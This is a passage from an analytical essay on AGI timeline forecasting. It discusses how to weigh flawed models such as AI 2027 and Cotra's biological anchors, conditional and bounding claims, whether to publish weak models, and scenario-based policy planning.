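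For AGI, the direction depends on the fallback. The next table uses a model with a 30% chance of being sound and two invented fallbacks. One fallback puts AGI later than the model does, and the other is wider than the model but gives the same probability for 2030.

| AGI by the end of | Model alone | With the later fallback | With the wider fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 2030 | 40% | 22.5% | 40% |
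| 2035 | 80% | 45% | 66% |
| 2060 | 99% | 75% | 89% |

The later fallback gives AGI a 5%, 15%, 30% and 65% chance by the four dates, and the wider one gives 15%, 40%, 60% and 85%. The later fallback moves the median from about 2031 to after 2035, while the wider one hardly moves it. Both raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, because the model's probability for that date was close to zero.

A wider range makes the average date later, since AGI can be decades late but can't arrive before today. If a model gives five years and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true wait might be two and a half years or ten. The midpoint on a ratio scale is still five years, but the average of the two is six and a quarter. A wider range can therefore justify moving the 90th percentile a lot while moving the median little or not at all.

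Moving the median later than the model's requires a reason to think that modelling mistakes usually make forecasts too early. One possible reason is that modellers include the obstacles they know about, and unknown ones will mostly cause delays. But modellers can also miss things that speed AI up. For the period after the automated coder, Lifland again expected unknown mistakes to make progress slower than the model predicts. He nevertheless raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's help with making chips and with the wider economy. Past corrections to timeline models have moved dates in both directions, so they don't establish whether mistakes usually make forecasts too early.

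Lifland's experience with the *AI 2027* model was weaker evidence for lengthening timelines than it seemed. When he judged in December 2025 that his later date had been better, no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was relying mainly on a newer model. His current view favors the earlier date. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, his adjustment from late 2030 to mid-2032 will have moved his median further from the truth, and an automated coder will have arrived near or before the early end of his range. The 2027 arrival is still a forecast, and Zvi's doubts about it are reasonable. But without an independent reason to expect a later date, the better response to unknown mistakes in a model is to widen the range at both ends and leave the median where it is.

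## What can be learned from a model whose date one does not believe

The argument for AGI around June 2027 needed all four bridging premises. A reader who rejects that date can still use a timeline model to support a weaker claim, which needs fewer premises or weaker versions of them.

### A limit on the date

Cotra's biological-anchors model treats computation as the only major obstacle to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It assumes developers will train such AI by brute-force trial and error. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky thinks AI is unlikely to develop that way and agrees with most criticisms he has heard of the model. He still values it for showing which dates would be surprising.

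Cotra projects that by 2060 a developer could afford about the largest training run anyone could imagine needing, for a system ten times the size of a human brain. By 2100, the projections have a developer able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. Researchers would also have had 40 or 80 years to find cheaper methods. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, and significantly surprised if it hadn't by 2100.

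The next table compares his probabilities with the results from Cotra's conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings, as listed in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

| Transformative AI by | Cotra's three settings | Karnofsky's view | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2%, 18%, 45% | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | Not given | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | 60%, 80%, 90% | About 67% | 33% to 80–90% |

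Karnofsky applied his own judgment to the model's output. He usually translates "mildly surprised" into a 60% to 65% chance, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

A latest plausible date still depends on the correspondence premise, because it assumes that enough computation can produce transformative AI. The other premises need to hold in only one direction. Effective compute can grow faster than in the model but not much slower, and the model can leave out shortcuts but not major obstacles. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress made her median date later than it should have been, but it would not invalidate a latest plausible date, because faster progress makes the computation affordable sooner.

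The same goes for an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, described in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if current methods would pay off only in the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better method first. That would make Cotra's median too late without affecting a claim about the latest plausible date. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky points out that Cotra also presents her report as setting limits.

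Estimating the earliest plausible date requires the opposite assumptions, and Karnofsky did worse at this. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. But correcting the model's inputs moves its median to the early 2030s, which implies a chance above 50% by 2036.

The later limits could still fail if some tasks can't be learned by trial and error at any scale, or if computing power stops growing. The blogger nostalgebraist complains that Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's Law continues. Alexander replies in his Astral Codex Ten post that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down. This is a good defence of a date in the 2030s, but a limit of 2100 requires Moore's Law to continue for much longer.

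### A claim with a condition

"If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach 167 hours in June 2027" is a much safer claim than "AGI will arrive in June 2027". It doesn't need the form and completeness premises, because it only says what happens if the trend continues. It still needs an accurate starting measurement, and its terms have to correspond to METR's chart, but not to AGI.

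titotal's curves for the 80% time horizon, drawn in June 2025, work well as conditional claims. This table gives four of the six, with the dates at which they reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| If the horizon | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at its 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Accelerates gently, as the whole series suggests | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
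| Follows METR's trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves. The forecasters under attack liked this part of the critique, and wrote in their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it would have suited their own blog. People who disagree about the date can accept the whole table and argue about which row to believe.

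A conditional claim also sets a minimum probability for its outcome. If a condition guarantees an outcome, the outcome is at least as likely as the condition. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that horizons will double at least every 131 days until June 2027 should therefore think there is at least a 30% chance of a one-month horizon by then. The chance could be higher, because the horizon might reach one month in some other way.

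Conditional claims often go wrong because they depend on an unstated condition. The claim about June 2027 assumes that METR keeps measuring the same thing, but METR has since changed its tasks. Readers may also forget the "if", especially when a graph shows only one curve.

### A claim that something could happen

None of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* thought 2027 was the median year for the events in the scenario, but they claimed it was plausible. That claim requires only that, as far as anyone knows, the four premises could all be true together. Even after corrections to its horizon method, the model gave about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at Lifland's settings, so the forecasters could still reasonably call 2027 a serious possibility.

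However, an early date in a simulation isn't enough to establish this. The 15-nanosecond test showed that the original model could give an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now, so an early date from that model isn't evidence of what AI could soon do. The curve in the first row of the table above is better support, because it reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2027 without the disputed accelerating equation. This support still depends on his threshold being right, and the same curve takes two years longer to reach Lifland's.

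A claim that something is possible also justifies less action than people may want. In a comment on titotal's post, Arepo accepted that nobody should dismiss AGI in 2027 out of hand, but thought it much less defensible to move a large share of charitable spending towards preparing for that year. "Possible" covers both a 2% chance and a 30% chance, which can justify very different budgets.

### Which unknown matters most

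A model can also show which of its inputs most deserves further research. In Alexander's simplified account of Cotra's model, correcting only the forecast for algorithms moves the predicted date of AGI 8.5 years earlier. The estimate of the computation AGI requires would have to fall by 4.7 orders of magnitude, or about 55,000-fold, to have the same effect.

Someone who never believed the 2050 date could still have learned from this that algorithmic progress deserved more of Cotra's time. The finding depends heavily on the form premise, because the equation determines how much each input matters. It requires a weaker measurement premise than the date does, since the range tried for each input has to include the true value, but nobody needs to know where in the range it lies.

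The ranking of inputs can change with those ranges. GPT-3, the leading system in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and AGI in Alexander's account needs 12 orders of magnitude more, or 10³⁵. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵, which would make the date 18 years later at the forecast growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. A critic who took that anchor seriously would have had good reason to study the compute requirement first. The most important unknown may also be missing from the model. The horizon formula has no separate term for AI's help with research, so it can't be used to test whether that help matters more than the starting horizon.

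### Whether to publish a weak model

titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint is that the *AI 2027* team presented one as rigorous research, attached it to a gripping story and promoted it widely, and that people then based life decisions on it. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. A casual reader who saw the graphs and data would probably assume that they supported the dates, even where the forecasters had relied on their own judgement.

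For example, the RE-Bench curve in the write-up implied that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used the forecasters' adjusted ranges, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up listed these ranges, but titotal thought it gave the impression that the curve had produced them.

False authority of this kind can leave a reader worse off than having no model. Take someone who would put AGI by 2030 at 15% without the model, and a model that gives 40%. If they are justified in thinking the model 30% likely to be sound, they should arrive at 22.5%. If impressive graphs convince them that it is 90% likely to be sound, they will arrive at 37.5%. That is 15 percentage points too high, whereas ignoring the model would have left them 7.5 points too low.

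titotal declined to offer a rival model, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts would make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when reality turned out stranger. The advice was to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would do serious damage if the forecast were wrong. Ben West, another commenter, asked which better model people should use for their decisions in the meantime.

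Lifland's main answer in the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* is that people can't avoid relying on some view of AGI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to give up a lot now for benefits spread over a career. They are in effect assuming that AGI is far away if they ignore it as too speculative, and that it may be close if they avoid all such commitments. Lifland would rather estimate the chance openly. A student who estimates a 10% chance of AGI arriving during the course, for instance, might decide that law school is still worthwhile.

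A rough model may be good enough for deciding whether to study law. Suppose the course takes three years from 2027, the graduate needs ten years of higher earnings to recover the cost, and AGI would end the degree's earnings advantage. The course then pays off only if AGI arrives after 2040. If AGI actually arrives in 2034, a model that gives 2030 still leads to the right decision, but one that gives 2050 doesn't.

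Lifland also finds "extreme uncertainty" too vague to act on. It could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which implies a 0.5% chance of AGI in the next five. It could also mean taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies. The two readings call for very different plans, and he thinks stating probabilities helps people choose between them. He agrees that plans should be robust, but says this includes being robust to AGI arriving soon.

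His case for publishing the model is stronger than his case for relying on its result. Because the team released its code and offered rewards for criticism, titotal could find a mistake that had moved the median by nine months. An intuitive estimate can't be corrected in that way. But the errors found in the model were large enough that readers shouldn't have placed much weight on the original dates. Lifland believes his explicit models are far better than his earlier, more intuitive estimates, but there is no AGI date to check either against.

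Astral Codex Ten criticises people who treat a model's possible errors as a reason to keep assuming that AI will change little. The errors in Cotra's model probably made its date too late, and rejecting *AI 2027* doesn't by itself justify a long timeline.

Most of titotal's complaint concerns how the forecasters presented the model. They could have addressed much of it by stating on the first page which curve produced the early dates and which numbers were guesses. This would have kept the benefits of publication and made readers less likely to trust the model more than it deserved. The remaining disagreement is about whether a poorly tested model improves on a careful person's intuition, and there isn't yet enough evidence to settle that.

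### Planning with scenarios instead of dates

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to settle on a date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments should likewise choose AI scenarios to prepare for that are plausible, hard to handle and would have serious consequences, especially where little preparation exists.

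The report separates measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from measures that make sense only on a particular timeline. It also bases different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, while labour policy can mostly respond to observed effects on jobs. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

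This reduces the need for exact probabilities but doesn't remove it. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrived by 2030, and would otherwise be wasted. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%, so a planner who puts that chance at 22.5% and one who puts it at 40% can both support it. If the programme costs $6 billion, the chance has to exceed 30%, and only the second planner can support it.

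Sarma and colleagues warn that pointing to the serious harm of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of spending, and that money spent on an unlikely scenario isn't available for present needs. They recommend actions that do reasonably well across many futures, but someone has to decide which futures to include. They concede that many of their recommended preparations would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years. A planner who leaves out that scenario has judged it unlikely enough to ignore.

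Planners can also rely less on forecasts by waiting for a warning sign. The report suggests that they reconsider long timelines when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. It advises against automatic responses, because it is hard to specify in advance what a threshold will mean, and AI has already passed several striking ones without much change in policy.

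Whether waiting is safe depends on how much time the warning gives. In the horizon formula, going from two-week projects (80 working hours) to one-year projects takes 4.6 doublings. That is about 20 months if horizons double every 131 days, and 14 months if they double every 89. The report says that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government that wants these in place before AI can do year-long projects would probably have to start before the warning sign appears, so it would need some view of how likely such AI is.
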